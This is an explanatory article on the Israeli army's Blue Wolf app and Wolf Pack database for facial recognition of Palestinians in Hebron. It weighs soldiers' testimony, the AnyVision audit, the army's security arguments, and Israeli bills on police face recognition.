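# Blue Wolf and Wolf Pack: the Israeli army's facial recognition of Palestinians in the West Bank

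## Hebron, facial recognition and the November 2021 report

Israeli soldiers in the occupied West Bank use Blue Wolf, a smartphone app, to photograph Palestinians and match their faces to stored profiles. Wolf Pack is the larger military database behind the app. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) treats both as secret. Elizabeth Dwoskin's *Israel escalates surveillance of Palestinians with facial recognition program in West Bank*, published in the Washington Post on 8 November 2021, gave the first detailed public account, based mainly on the testimony of former soldiers.

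### Military rule, identity cards and checkpoints

Israel captured the West Bank in the 1967 Middle East war and has held it under military rule since. The Palestinian Authority, created under the 1990s peace agreements, administers the main towns. Other states do not recognise Israel's right to control the territory, and most consider the Israeli settlements there illegal. Israel disputes this, citing biblical and historical ties and security. *Israel seizes powers over Hebron shrine from Palestinian Authority* (Reuters, 2026) describes both positions. Palestinians in the West Bank have no Israeli citizenship and cannot vote in Israeli elections.

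A Palestinian who wants to work in Israel needs a military permit and a biometric identity card, which is tied to a stored photograph and fingerprints. Israel introduced the cards in 1999 for labourers crossing from Gaza, and by 2004 every Palestinian worker in Gaza and the West Bank had one, according to the anthropologist Goodfriend's *Algorithmic State Violence* (2023). Inside the West Bank, Israel has run a system of closures since the mid-1990s. Since 2000, when the Palestinian uprising known as the second intifada began, it has added hundreds of checkpoints, road gates and earth mounds, according to Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023). Israel says the restrictions are for protection from attackers, after the suicide bombings of those years.

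At a checkpoint, a soldier can use a person's identity card to identify them and find whatever the army has on file about them. With facial recognition, the soldier can do both without the card.

### Hebron's two sectors

Hebron, in the southern West Bank, and East Jerusalem are the only cities in the occupied territories with Israeli settlements inside them. Hebron's settlers live near the Tomb of the Patriarchs, or Ibrahimi Mosque, a shrine holy to Jews and Muslims where a settler killed 29 Muslim worshippers in 1994. A 1997 agreement split the city into H1, about 80 per cent of Hebron, which the Palestinian Authority took over, and H2, which includes the Old City. According to the Israeli anti-settlement group Peace Now, Israel kept control of security in H2 while the Palestinian municipality continued to run civil affairs.

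Estimates of H2's population vary. *The Humanitarian Impact of Israeli Settlements in Hebron City* (2018), by the UN's humanitarian office (OCHA), gives about 40,000 Palestinians and a few hundred settlers. Another OCHA estimate is 33,749 Palestinians. Amnesty International gives some 33,000 Palestinians and 850 settlers, and +972 Magazine's *‘Like walking into a cage’* (2026) puts the number of settlers at about 900. The recent figures imply around forty Palestinians for each settler.

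Restrictions most affect the roughly 7,000 Palestinians who live in the closed and restricted zones around the settlements. Since October 2023, they have had to enter and leave through three main checkpoints that are open from 7 a.m. to 8 p.m., according to OCHA's *Humanitarian Situation Update #343* (2025). OCHA's *West Bank Access Restrictions* (2023) recorded 80 obstacles across H2, including 28 checkpoints. Settlers do not have to use the checkpoints.

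In June 2026 Israel's finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, announced that Israel had taken over planning and construction powers at the shrine and the nearby settlement, and that the 1997 agreement was cancelled. The Foreign Ministry contradicted his claim about the agreement the same day, +972 Magazine reported. The dispute concerns who may build. The army's security control of H2, under which soldiers stop and photograph residents, long predates it.

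### How a computer matches a face

Face recognition software first finds the face in a photograph and crops it to a standard position. A neural network then converts the image into a template, a list of numbers that is often several hundred long. The network is trained to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people.

To compare two faces, the software calculates a similarity score from their templates and counts any score above a chosen threshold as a match. Raising the threshold makes the software miss more people it should recognise, particularly in blurred or badly lit pictures, while lowering it produces more false matches between strangers. No threshold eliminates both errors, so the choice depends on which one the operator considers worse.

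The same comparison is used for two tasks. One-to-one verification compares a new photograph with a stored one to check that a face belongs to the person named on a document. One-to-many identification searches the whole database to identify an unknown face. This works only if the person has already been enrolled, meaning that their face and identity details have been added to the database. According to the former soldiers, Blue Wolf does both one-to-many identification and enrolment on the same phone.

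Searching a large database multiplies the chances of error. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a database holds a million profiles and that the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. Then

expected false matches per search ≈ database size × false match rate = 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1.

Software that wrongly accepts one impostor in a million in one-to-one checks would produce about one false match, on average, each time it searched a million profiles. With 10,000 profiles, about one search in a hundred would produce a false match.

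The harm this does depends partly on whether the person in front of the camera has a profile. If they do, their profile will usually score higher than the stranger's, and an app that displays only the best result will show the right one. If they don't, as is common while a database is still filling up, the stranger's profile may appear alone. The calculation also assumes that all pairs of people are equally easy to tell apart, but brothers and sisters are harder to distinguish.

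No accuracy figure for Blue Wolf appears to be public. The Washington Post printed none, and the army did not comment on the concerns about facial recognition that the newspaper raised. In WNYC Studios' *Israeli Military Surveillance Program Targets And Monitors Palestinians Using Facial Recognition Technology*, Dwoskin cited only research on other systems, which has found lower accuracy for women and for people with darker skin, and the possibility that headscarves hide part of the face. Both are reasons to doubt the app's matches.

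### AnyVision and the crossings into Israel

Before Blue Wolf, the army had a face recognition programme that it discussed openly. In 2019 it announced face-scanning kiosks at the main crossings through which West Bank Palestinians enter Israel. AnyVision, an Israeli startup, supplied the software, a company spokesman confirmed to NPR in *Face Recognition Lets Palestinians Cross Israeli Checkposts Fast, But Raises Concerns*.

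The kiosks perform one-to-one verification. A permit applicant first goes to an Israeli military office, where staff take a photograph and fingerprints. At the crossing, the worker places the electronic card on a sensor and looks into a camera, and the software compares the face with the photograph on file. By August 2019 the database held about 450,000 people, roughly one in six West Bank Palestinians, up from a reported 383,000 in May. An AnyVision presentation cited by NPR advertised a 99.9 per cent identification rate. This is the company's own figure, and it does not indicate the size of the database searched or measure Blue Wolf's accuracy.

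Israel spent more than $85 million upgrading Qalandia, a busy crossing near Jerusalem, and several other crossings. Workers who had queued for up to two hours at Qalandia now got through in about ten minutes, according to *Israel invests in high-tech upgrades at West Bank crossings* (Ben Zion, 2019). Several told reporters they were glad of the change. The Israeli human rights group B'Tselem objected that workers had no way to refuse the face scan. COGAT, the Defence Ministry body for civilian affairs in the West Bank, confirmed to Ben Zion that the crossing used face recognition but would not say whether the data was used elsewhere.

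By then the Israeli business paper TheMarker had reported that, besides its checkpoint work, AnyVision was helping the army with cameras deep inside the West Bank to spot and follow potential assailants, according to the Jewish Independent's *Israeli facial recognition start-up secretly tracking Palestinians* (2019). In October, five sources told Solon (2019), for the NBC News article *Why did Microsoft fund an Israeli firm that surveils West Bank Palestinians?*, that AnyVision's technology powered a secret surveillance project throughout the territory. One of them said it was nicknamed "Google Ayosh", after a Hebrew term for the occupied territories, though Google was not involved. Solon had also seen a photograph of the AnyVision team accepting the Israel Defense Prize, with a certificate praising its contribution to preventing terror attacks.

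AnyVision's chief executive first denied any knowledge of the project and threatened to sue. The company later apologised for the outburst, then denied involvement in anything beyond the checkpoints. The army declined to comment. Another Israeli firm, TSG, was also a possible supplier. It had said in an interview that it had added face recognition to a system that tracked cars on West Bank roads. Neither this reporting nor the Washington Post identifies the maker of Blue Wolf's matching software.

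Microsoft's venture fund, M12, joined a $74 million funding round for AnyVision in June 2019. Six months earlier, Microsoft had published principles under which it would not deploy face recognition where the technology endangered democratic freedoms. After the NBC report, Microsoft ordered an audit, and Israel Hayom (2019) reported that former US attorney general Eric Holder would lead it with a team from the law firm Covington & Burling.

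M12 published the audit's result on 27 March 2020 in *Joint statement by Microsoft & AnyVision* (2020). The auditors concluded, on the available evidence, that AnyVision's technology "has not previously and does not currently power a mass surveillance ..." of the kind alleged in the West Bank. They confirmed that it was used at the checkpoints. They also acknowledged that legal restrictions on disclosing sensitive information had limited their review, a caveat quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft pulls out of AnyVision investment following surveillance controversy*. This limitation is serious because the alleged project was classified. The audit weakens the NBC account but does not refute it, and it came too early to provide much evidence about Blue Wolf, which Goodfriend dates to 2020 at the earliest.

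Microsoft announced in the same statement that it would sell its stake, explaining that a minority investor has too little oversight of a company selling sensitive technology. The Washington Post reported in November 2021 that, according to Microsoft, it left during the fighting between Israel and Hamas "in May", which would be May 2021, fourteen months after the joint statement. Microsoft's own dated announcement is the better source for when it decided to sell. Perhaps the sale took longer, but the joint statement gives no completion date.

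### How Dwoskin got the story

Dwoskin, then the Washington Post's Silicon Valley correspondent, wanted to find out how extensive digital surveillance was in the occupied territories. She said on WNYC Studios that at first nobody in Israel could tell her, because the army makes broad claims of state secrecy about its technology. Residents of Hebron told her that for six or seven months soldiers at the checkpoints had been recognising them before they showed their identity cards. A soldier later told her that the army had expanded face recognition there.

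She interviewed two former soldiers. The newspaper also had accounts that those two and four others had given to Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation of army veterans that opposes the occupation and publishes soldiers' testimony. All six soldiers were anonymous because they feared social and professional consequences. The newspaper also obtained a screenshot of the app.

Support among the six varies by claim. All of them described an app linked to a database on mobile devices. Five of them, along with the screenshot, support the account of coloured signals that indicate whether a soldier should detain someone, arrest them or let them go. The description of Wolf Pack as a separate and much larger database comes from one former soldier with first-hand knowledge of it.

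Breaking the Silence repeated the main points to the news agency AFP the following day, in an interview carried in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Using Facial Recognition Surveillance in Palestinian City*. The organisation had helped to gather the testimony, so the interview hardly counts as a second source. The WNYC host also gave a higher figure than the Washington Post, speaking of "tens of thousands" of people photographed. The Post had said only that the total was unclear and ran at least well into the thousands.

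Before Dwoskin's article, the army had acknowledged White Wolf in an Israeli publication in 2019, written about Hebron Smart City on its website in 2020, and used the name Blue Wolf in a recruitment brochure in June 2021. The article added details of how the Blue Wolf app worked and how soldiers had filled its database, including through competitions between units to take the most photographs. It also revealed Wolf Pack. The army spoke of "routine security operations" and would not discuss its capabilities.

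The names are easy to confuse. Red Wolf, the last in the table, became public only with Amnesty's research in 2023.

| Name | What it is | Where the description comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Wolf | Army smartphone app for photographing Palestinians, adding them to a database and looking them up | Six former soldiers |
| Wolf Pack | Larger military database with profiles of nearly all West Bank Palestinians; Blue Wolf's database is a reduced version | One former soldier |
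| White Wolf | Related app with which settlement security volunteers scan a Palestinian's identity card before entry | One former soldier; the army has acknowledged the app |
| Hebron Smart City | The army's network of cameras and sensors in Hebron | Former soldiers and the army's website |
| Red Wolf | Face recognition system at military checkpoints in Hebron | Amnesty International |

The sources disagree about how the Blue Wolf app relates to Wolf Pack. Goodfriend treats Wolf Pack as the app's own database. Dwoskin's source, a soldier who had used the system, described two databases and said that Wolf Pack opened only on desktop computers in more secure places. The soldier's first-hand experience favours the second account. The difference affects how much a soldier on patrol can read about the person he has just photographed.

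## What soldiers said about using the app

### Ten faces

A first sergeant in the Nahal Brigade's 50th Battalion, an infantry unit, described step by step how soldiers used Blue Wolf on the streets of Hebron in 2020. Breaking the Silence published the interview as *The military wants to enter the people into its system for control*.

A patrol set out with orders to photograph ten people. The sergeant stopped a man in the street, wished him good morning and asked for his identity card. Using the app on a Galaxy phone, the sergeant entered the card's number, photographed the card, asked to take the man's picture for the database and took it. The database then linked the man's face to his identity number.

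Soldiers called this pairing a "match", although in face recognition the word normally means that the software has found two pictures of the same person. A soldier who worked at a checkpoint in 2020 explained the army's usage to Breaking the Silence in *The computer already knows them*. Soldiers made matches by going through the photographs on the checkpoint's Red Wolf computer and attaching an identity number to each face. Patrols did the same in the street with Blue Wolf, so an order for ten matches was an order to enrol ten people. Such quotas show how fast the army wanted the database to grow, but not how often the software recognised anyone.

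The photographs became useful later, when soldiers prepared for arrests. The sergeant would enter the wanted man's name and identity number, and the app would show his picture. The soldiers already had the name and needed the face, so a photo album indexed by identity number would have worked without face recognition. Sometimes the army had no picture because the man had never passed a checkpoint or a camera, and then the soldiers did not know whom to look for. The sergeant said that going on arrests made you understand why the army was so preoccupied with taking photos.

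That remark suggests that the checkpoint cameras and the soldiers' phones feed the same store of pictures. Nadav Weiman, then deputy director of Breaking the Silence, similarly told the news agency AFP that the army had integrated Hebron's security cameras into Blue Wolf (Simon, 2021). Neither he nor the sergeant explained how the link worked.

The sergeant first said that registration made life easier for both sides by sparing them the routine with the card, then dismissed this as one of the lies told to the soldiers under the sergeant's command. The sergeant thought the army wanted people in its system to control them. As a junior commander, the sergeant knew what orders the patrol received and what it told people, but was giving an opinion about the motives of the officers who commissioned the app.

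### Refusals, and photographs of women

The sergeant had never heard of anyone refusing a photograph and said people "can't say no". But another soldier, who patrolled Hebron in the same year, told the Washington Post that while children tended to pose, elderly people, and older women in particular, often resisted. He found it traumatic to photograph people by force. Goodfriend quotes a further testimony from 2020, *The point was to take photos*, in which a veteran recalled people telling four armed soldiers that they were not willing to have their picture taken, and said that an assertive squad commander would photograph them anyway.

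The soldiers also disagree about women. The sergeant said that soldiers photographed a woman's card but not her face. But if older women elsewhere resisted the camera, some patrols must at least have tried to photograph them. Ori Givati, advocacy director of Breaking the Silence, told Simon that soldiers photographed every Palestinian they saw. The sergeant at first said much the same, then qualified it. As commander, the sergeant chose whom to stop, and picked young men rather than a shopkeeper at work or an old woman sitting outside her house.

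The practice probably varied between commanders. The sergeant's choices may also explain why nobody refused, since the patrol did not ask old women, who might have objected. The photographs were still not voluntary. The sergeant asked politely, but as an armed soldier in a city under military control, and thought that people understood their situation.

### The colours, and what a soldier can read

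When a new photograph matches a stored profile, the phone flashes a colour. Yellow means the soldier should detain the person, red means arrest them immediately and green means let them pass. Givati told Simon that after a yellow result, the soldier holds the person while consulting a superior. Givati also said that if the app returns no result, the person is not yet in the system and the soldier is prompted to collect their details. The software can also fail to recognise someone already on file, though entering their identity number should reveal the mistake.

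Goodfriend translates the colours slightly differently, with red for "detained" and yellow for "delayed". The lieutenant whose testimony she cites at that point does not mention colours, so the Washington Post's better-attested version is safer.

That lieutenant served in the Civil Administration, the military body that handles Palestinians' permits, and spoke to Breaking the Silence about the system as it stood in 2021. In *They scan the face*, the lieutenant said that the information in Blue Wolf had a very low security classification. It showed soldiers whether a person had a permit or was under a movement restriction, and "that's it". If a person was restricted, the system showed which body had ordered the restriction (the Shin Bet security service, the police or the army's operations branch) but not why.

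None of the soldiers explained who assigns each person's colour. The lieutenant's description suggests that the app passes on decisions the security services have already made, and that the software itself only works out whose record to open. If so, the main danger of a false match is that a soldier carries out an instruction about somebody else.

The lieutenant's account also suggests that face recognition was the fallback. Soldiers normally scanned the barcode on the smartcard that many Palestinians carry for permits, and scanned the face of someone who had only an ordinary identity card. Scanning a barcode avoids the risk of mistaking one brother for another, so how much the accuracy of face recognition matters depends on how often soldiers use it instead of the barcode. Nobody has published a figure for that.

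The lieutenant's testimony is the most favourable to Blue Wolf of any published. Before the app, a soldier who wanted to check someone called the company's operations room, which called the brigade, which called the district office of the Civil Administration. The answer took twenty minutes to half an hour. The lieutenant had watched a platoon commander aim a weapon at a man who was walking from a supermarket to find a lift. The commander had no Blue Wolf and kept the man there while he waited for approval. This happened at Gush Etzion Junction, between Bethlehem and Hebron, where there had been three attempted stabbings in the previous three months.

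The app would probably have shortened the man's wait, but the rule would still have kept him from walking there without a check. A quicker check also takes a soldier less effort, so soldiers may make more of them. The testimony includes no figures showing whether Palestinians now spend more or less time being stopped.

### Wolf Pack

A soldier who had used Wolf Pack, the larger database, which is available only on secure desktop computers, described it to the Washington Post as the army's secret "Facebook for Palestinians". The soldier said it held photographs, family history, education and a security rating for almost every Palestinian in the West Bank.

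In May 2022 a staff member of Breaking the Silence, a former soldier, gave Amnesty International a similar but shorter list: names, addresses, relatives, photographs and whatever else the Civil Administration might collect. He did not mention education or a security rating, so those two items still have only one source. Amnesty International also credits the Washington Post with reporting that Wolf Pack holds permits and licence plates, but the newspaper's description of the database includes neither.

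Soldiers in the field used to consult Wolf Pack by phoning a "war room", where an operator with access to the database told them whether to let the person through or make an arrest. Amnesty International took this account partly from *Military Rule*, a booklet that Breaking the Silence published in July 2022. According to The New Arab, the booklet contains testimony from some 50 soldiers who had served in COGAT. Breaking the Silence says they served between 2011 and 2021. The lieutenant described much the same chain of calls but never used the name Wolf Pack, referring instead to a system called "Resident Information" that only members of the unit could open. This may be part of Wolf Pack or a separate database.

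Accounts conflict over what the app shows soldiers. According to Amnesty International, it gives instant access to the information in Wolf Pack. Haaretz's *Israeli soldiers not allowed off shifts until they enter 50 Palestinian names*, published in March 2022, lists some of the details in the Blue Wolf system: identity number, age, gender, residence, vehicle licence plates, contacts with other people and permission to work in Israel. That is much more than the permits and restrictions the lieutenant described.

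The accounts conflict less if the system stores more than it displays. The lieutenant is the better witness to what the app displays, having worked with the data, and the lieutenant's account fits the Wolf Pack user's description of a reduced version. But both were describing the app in 2021 or earlier, and the army may have widened access since.

### The contest

To fill the database, the army had units across the West Bank compete to take the most photographs, and the winners got prizes such as a night off. The soldier who had patrolled Hebron told the Washington Post that his unit had to take as many photographs as it could in a given week, using an old army phone on daily missions that often lasted eight hours. Each unit took hundreds of photographs a week, and one former soldier said that the unit was expected to take at least 1,500.

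Amnesty International describes Blue Wolf itself as a "gamified" system that ranks units by the number of pictures they take. The newspaper reported a competition but did not say who kept score, so commanders could have run it outside the app. Amnesty International also cites an army instructional video about the app, which the Israeli news site Ynet covered in December 2021 under a headline that mentioned prizes.

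Individual patrols had much smaller targets. The first sergeant's order was for ten faces, and the veteran whom Goodfriend quotes remembered a commander asking for at least twenty matches before a guard shift. How these fit with 1,500 depends on what "unit" means, which the Washington Post does not specify. If the figure is weekly, then

1,500 ÷ 10 = 150 patrols a week, or about 21 a day;

1,500 ÷ 20 = 75 shifts a week, or about 11 a day.

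A battalion of several hundred soldiers could keep that up, but a platoon of about thirty hardly could. The newspaper put the actual totals in the hundreds, so 1,500 may also have been a target that units often missed.

Goodfriend concludes from the 1,500 that each soldier had to photograph at least fifty Palestinians on every shift, but nobody can work that out without knowing the size of the unit and the number of shifts. Her figure of fifty comes from a Haaretz report about a later order.

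One former soldier said that by autumn 2021 the big push for photographs had slowed, though troops still used the app to identify people. He gave no reason, but a drive like this would run out of new faces fairly quickly in a small area. At 1,500 new people a week, soldiers would need 22 weeks to photograph 33,000, roughly the number of Palestinians in H2.

The slowdown did not last, or did not reach every unit. In March 2022 soldiers told Haaretz that their commanders had ordered them to enter at least 50 Palestinians into the app on every shift at a checkpoint or guard post. Anyone who fell short would have to stay on duty until they reached 50. The soldiers blamed a competition within Central Command, which is responsible for the West Bank, and said their officers wanted to impress their superiors.

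A group of combat soldiers who had just begun their deployment protested against building the database. One complained that it had become their main mission, at the expense of protecting the public. Others felt it went against their conscience. The commanders replied by repeating the order.

### How many witnesses stand behind each claim

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Yellow means detain, red arrest, green let pass | Five former soldiers and a screenshot, in the Washington Post |
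| Wolf Pack profiles include education and a security rating | One former soldier, in the Washington Post |
| Blue Wolf shows a soldier only permits and restrictions | One lieutenant, to Breaking the Silence |
| A unit had to take at least 1,500 photographs | One former soldier, in the Washington Post |
| Units competed for prizes such as a night off | Former soldiers, number not given, in the Washington Post |
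| The push for photographs slowed in 2021 | One former soldier, in the Washington Post |
| Soldiers had to enter 50 people a shift in 2022 | Soldiers, number not given, in Haaretz |

Amnesty International found the evidence for the app "ample", citing four testimonies, media reports and the instructional video. But its research adds less to this count than it might seem to, because it and the Washington Post relied largely on the same source for soldiers' accounts. Breaking the Silence had gathered the four testimonies and supplied much of the material for the newspaper's article. Amnesty International also had newer testimony from Breaking the Silence, given by military personnel who had served in early 2022, including a commander and two officers.

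In May 2023 the New Israel Fund, a donor to Breaking the Silence, circulated an interview with a reserve soldier. It matches *The computer already knows them* almost answer for answer, so it is not a new source either. The translations differ on whether a battalion or a division ran the contest to enter the most new names, so the exact military terms in these texts may not be reliable.

Haaretz provides the best independent support. Soldiers spoke to the newspaper themselves, and it does not mention Breaking the Silence as a go-between. They confirm the quotas and the competition, but not the colours or the contents of Wolf Pack. The testimony describes Blue Wolf between 2020 and early 2022, as no soldier's account of later service appears to be public.

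### Breaking the Silence as a source

Soldiers who had served in Hebron founded Breaking the Silence in March 2004. It has since interviewed more than 1,400 soldiers, and says its work "aims to bring an end to the occupation". Its interviewers are themselves veterans and have a year's training.

Breaking the Silence says it checks testimony in two stages. Researchers first confirm the witness's identity and where he served. They then compare the events he describes with other sources, such as soldiers who were in the area, police officers, journalists, Palestinian residents and army publications. Legal advisers and Israel's military censor read the text before it is published. The process usually takes several months to a year.

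The organisation says that nobody has ever proved one of its testimonies false, a claim that is hard for outsiders to test. It also says that it has caught impostors, including Oren Hazan, a member of parliament for the right-wing Likud party, who offered a story about fighting in the 2014 Gaza war when he had never served in combat. Catching Hazan is some evidence that the first stage works. The censor's approval is only weak evidence that a testimony is true, because the censor's job is to protect military secrets, and a false story may contain none. Censorship could also make the published accounts of Blue Wolf less complete than what the soldiers said.

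In The Irish Times' *Israeli soldiers speak out on abuse of Palestinians*, a spokesman for the Israeli embassy in Dublin called Breaking the Silence a political organisation devoted to tarnishing the army's reputation and said it represented an insignificant minority of veterans. NGO Monitor's critical profile, *Breaking the Silence (Shovrim Shtika)*, groups it with other "politicized NGOs". Breaking the Silence answers that it presents the side of the soldiers Israeli society sent to the territories, and that this is the only side they can testify about.

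As critics say, these witnesses are not a random sample, since soldiers who dislike what they did are more likely to come forward. One of the two soldiers the Washington Post interviewed, a former member of an intelligence unit, said she spoke out because the surveillance in Hebron was a "total violation of privacy of an entire people". Such testimony cannot show how most soldiers felt about Blue Wolf, and it may overstate how often patrols used force. It is much better evidence of what appeared on the screen, because the colour a phone displayed did not depend on the soldier's politics. The lieutenant, speaking to the same organisation, also said the app spared people a long wait at gunpoint.

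The Israeli group Ad Kan, in a document hosted by the Norwegian pro-Israel organisation MIFF (2021), complained that most of Breaking the Silence's 111 testimonies on the 2014 Gaza war were "feeling-based". It said that others described one event several times as if it were several events, so that readers would mistake one incident for a pattern. The testimonies came from just over 60 witnesses, according to Human Rights Watch (2015). Breaking the Silence says that it sometimes publishes several testimonies about one incident because each adds something, and that it verifies facts but cannot verify feelings.

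A reader of the Blue Wolf accounts could count one soldier twice, because nobody outside the organisation can tell whether the first sergeant with the order for ten faces, or the veteran told to bring twenty, is also one of the six soldiers in the Washington Post. The organisation knows its witnesses' names and interviews them face to face. Dozens have testified publicly, but it withholds the names of the rest because soldiers who speak to it face threats and social pressure in Israel. It has also defended that anonymity against prosecutors, who asked a court to make it hand over details that could have exposed a soldier whose testimony raised suspicions of war crimes. They dropped the request in March 2017, according to Index on Censorship.

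## What the Israeli army has said, and the legal dispute

### White Wolf, the smart city and the brochure

In 2019 the army acknowledged White Wolf, the app settlement guards use, in an Israeli publication that the Washington Post calls right-wing but does not name. The Civil Administration lieutenant told Breaking the Silence that White Wolf shows whether a Palestinian arriving for work has a permit and, like Blue Wolf, which body imposed any restriction. The lieutenant said Border Police officers at crossings also used it. Settlers may not detain anyone, so a guard who finds a restriction can refuse the worker entry but needs soldiers or police to hold him.

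Accounts differ on when White Wolf began. Middle East Eye's *Meet Blue Wolf, the app Israel uses to spy on Palestinians* gives 2016 and adds that Israel says the app is for preventing attacks on settlers and soldiers, but cites no source for either claim. An article in the AI Incident Database dates the roll-out to 2019, but then describes the face-scanning kiosks at the crossings into Israel, so it probably confuses the two systems. Neither the lieutenant nor the Post mentions White Wolf scanning faces.

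The army said more about Hebron Smart City. In October 2020 a commander, Amit Cohen, said its sensors could tell "what is unusual and what is not" and get information to soldiers quickly, according to Goodfriend, who cites Israel Hayom. In an article on its website that year, the army called the project a "major milestone". The article showed women soldiers at monitors and in virtual-reality goggles, and described cameras and radars across the city that could "recognize any movement or unfamiliar noise". None of these capabilities requires identifying people by their faces.

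The June 2021 recruiting brochure came closer. It invited soldiers to join "a new platoon" that "will turn you into a Blue Wolf", and promised smart cameras and sensors that could detect suspicious activity "and the movement of wanted people". Following wanted people requires a way to identify them, but that could be a number plate or a phone rather than a face. The brochure uses "Blue Wolf" to mean a soldier, and the passages the Post quotes mention neither a phone app nor a database of photographs. It therefore confirms the name and the general purpose, but little of what the former soldiers described. The army's instructional video about the app is better confirmation.

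### The reply to the Washington Post

When the Post asked about the surveillance programme, the army said that "routine security operations" were part of the fight against terrorism and of efforts to "improve the quality of life for the Palestinian population". It said it could not comment on its "operational capabilities in this context". It did not confirm or deny that the app, the database or the competition for photographs existed, or explain how photographing Palestinians improved their quality of life.

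The Times of Israel's *IDF building facial recognition database of Palestinians in Hebron* repeated the army's reply, and The Jerusalem Post printed no army statement. Levy (2021), in Israel Hayom's *Israel expands use of facial recognition tools in West Bank*, reports the army as saying that deploying "the sophisticated system" was part of the war on terror, which would amount to confirming that the system exists.

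But the words about deploying a system are Levy's own, not part of the quotation. Levy also writes that the app compares faces with a database of "suspected terrorist operatives", whereas the Post described a database that soldiers filled with children and old people. The army's reply to the news agency AFP, carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, likewise referred only to "routine security operations". The Post's wording is therefore safer. In 2023 the army again declined to discuss its capabilities when journalists asked about Amnesty's findings, according to Jordan News' *Israel is increasingly relying on facial recognition*.

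### The security case

Settlers in H2 live close to their Palestinian neighbours, and an attacker may look like anyone else. The IDF's *Safely Preventing Terror Attacks* (2018) cited increasing attacks in Hebron as the reason for a new screening room at the entrance to Kiryat Arba, a settlement beside the city. A soldier behind bulletproof glass watches a scan and can spot a knife without going near the person carrying it. A computer identifies Palestinians with entry permits so that they get through faster.

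The following year the army planned to give West Bank troops smartwatches that would warn them of suspicious movements nearby and gain them "a few extra seconds" before an attack, according to Israel Hayom's *Smartwatches to help IDF troops locate terrorists in time* (2019). The same reasoning supports Blue Wolf, because a soldier who can see at once that a man has a clean record has less reason to point a gun at him.

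Dany Tirza, a retired general who planned the route of Israel's separation barrier, made the fullest argument for biometrics in an interview with Goodfriend in February 2022. He said that during and after the second intifada, the army treated every young man between 17 and 25 as a possible terrorist, especially if he was single and came from a refugee camp. Soldiers strip-searched and questioned these men, but attackers who did not fit the profile still got through. Tirza said biometrics would let the army "find the right people, and leave everyone else alone".

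Tirza has a commercial interest in this argument. He founded a biometric surveillance company and now markets body cameras with face recognition to armies and police forces. When Goodfriend pressed him for specific examples of the benefits, he gave only general answers.

He also did not address the fact that face recognition can clear an innocent man only if his face is already in the database. Soldiers must therefore stop and photograph innocent people before the system can help them leave those people alone. That might be worthwhile if soldiers photographed each person once and then made fewer stops, but no published figures show that stops became rarer.

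The soldiers' testimony supports part of the security case. The lieutenant described quicker checks, and the sergeant with the order for ten faces used the app to prepare for arrests. The sergeant also dismissed the convenience argument in testimony to Breaking the Silence. That dismissal concerns the army's motives, so checks could still have been quicker, but it weakens the army's claim that quality of life was one of its aims.

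Haaretz's *Have You Heard About Blue Wolf?* (2021), a commentary that draws on soldiers' testimony, concedes that the app may reduce friction and speed up identification, but argues that the army has another aim, to create what soldiers call "a sense of persecution". Patrols set up surprise checkpoints and enter homes at night so that Palestinians feel the army could appear anywhere. Soldiers often said that nobody kept their sketches and notes of those homes, so the army can hardly have wanted the information. The commentary argues that stopping people at random to photograph them serves the same purpose.

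The comparison with the night raids is limited, because the army keeps Blue Wolf's photographs and uses them for arrests. But the same practice can both intimidate people and gather intelligence, and choosing people at random fits the commentary's account better than Tirza's. Soldiers' complaint in 2022 that filling the database had displaced their work of protecting the public also fits the commentary's account better.

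It is unclear whether Blue Wolf prevents attacks. Goodfriend notes that biometric surveillance did not stop a series of attacks inside Israel in spring 2022. That year Palestinian assailants killed 29 Israelis, and Israeli forces killed 167 Palestinians in the West Bank and East Jerusalem, which made it the deadliest year in almost two decades. The violence counts against any promise that the technology would calm the territory. But nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without it, and a phone app in Hebron could hardly have stopped an attacker who never met a patrol carrying it. The army gave the Post and AFP no figure for attacks prevented or wanted people caught.

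### The demand that the army stop

Roni Pelli, a lawyer with the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, called the programme a severe violation of basic rights, including privacy, after the Post told her about it, and said the military "must immediately desist". She objected in particular to rewarding soldiers for photographing as many men, women and children as possible, and contrasted Hebron with developed countries that restrict the technology. The contrast is only partly fair, because although at least a dozen American cities had banned official use of face recognition, 20 US federal agencies had told government auditors that they used it.

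The army evidently did not stop, since four months later soldiers told Haaretz they had been ordered to enter 50 people into the system each shift. It is unclear whether anyone pursued the matter. Neither the Post nor Goodfriend, writing almost two years later, mentions a court petition, a freedom of information request or a question in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, about Blue Wolf.

An earlier legal complaint concerned a different army app, Al-Munasiq, which was for Palestinians with permits. Two lawyers had written repeatedly, accusing the authorities of exploiting the coronavirus crisis to get permit holders to use it. The Israeli Civil Administration (2020) replied to them in May 2020.

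### Police cameras inside Israel

Israeli politicians have argued for years over whether the police may use face recognition on the streets of Israel itself. By November 2021 a proposal for such cameras had met substantial opposition, including from the government's privacy agency. When a ministerial committee considered a bill in 2022, Pnina Tamano-Shata was the only minister to oppose it, warning of "excessive enforcement of particular populations". Gideon Saar, the justice minister, replied that when it came to terror he took the invasion of privacy "with a grain of salt", according to Biometric Update's *Draft bill allows Israeli police access to face biometrics from public CCTV*.

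The next government introduced its own version, which critics called the "Big Brother bill". The ministerial committee gave it preliminary approval in September 2023, as Biometric Update reported in *Proposal for Israeli police use of live public facial recognition*. The opposition objected that the bill infringed on privacy and democracy, according to The Media Line's *Israeli Ministerial Committee Greenlights Facial Recognition Cameras in Public Spaces*.

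A draft bill described in law.co.il's *Israeli Ministerial Committee for Legislation Authorizes Police use of Facial Recognition Technology* would let police pass camera data to the Shin Bet and Military Intelligence. The lawyers Ravia and Hammer explain that police could also load the identities of people of interest into the facial recognition system, then track them live or search for them in old footage. The police would have to report every year to the Knesset and the attorney general, who had approved the bill as constitutional.

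The bill still needed the Knesset's approval, and its status in 2026 is unclear. A separate police bill passed its first reading unanimously in July 2026, according to IsraelInfo's *Кнессет одобрил расширение полномочий полиции*. It concerns searches for illegal weapons and would let officers seize security cameras and recordings without a court order. The army's power to access private security cameras without the owners' consent also rests on a temporary order that the Knesset votes to extend, according to Ynet News' *Approved in first reading*.

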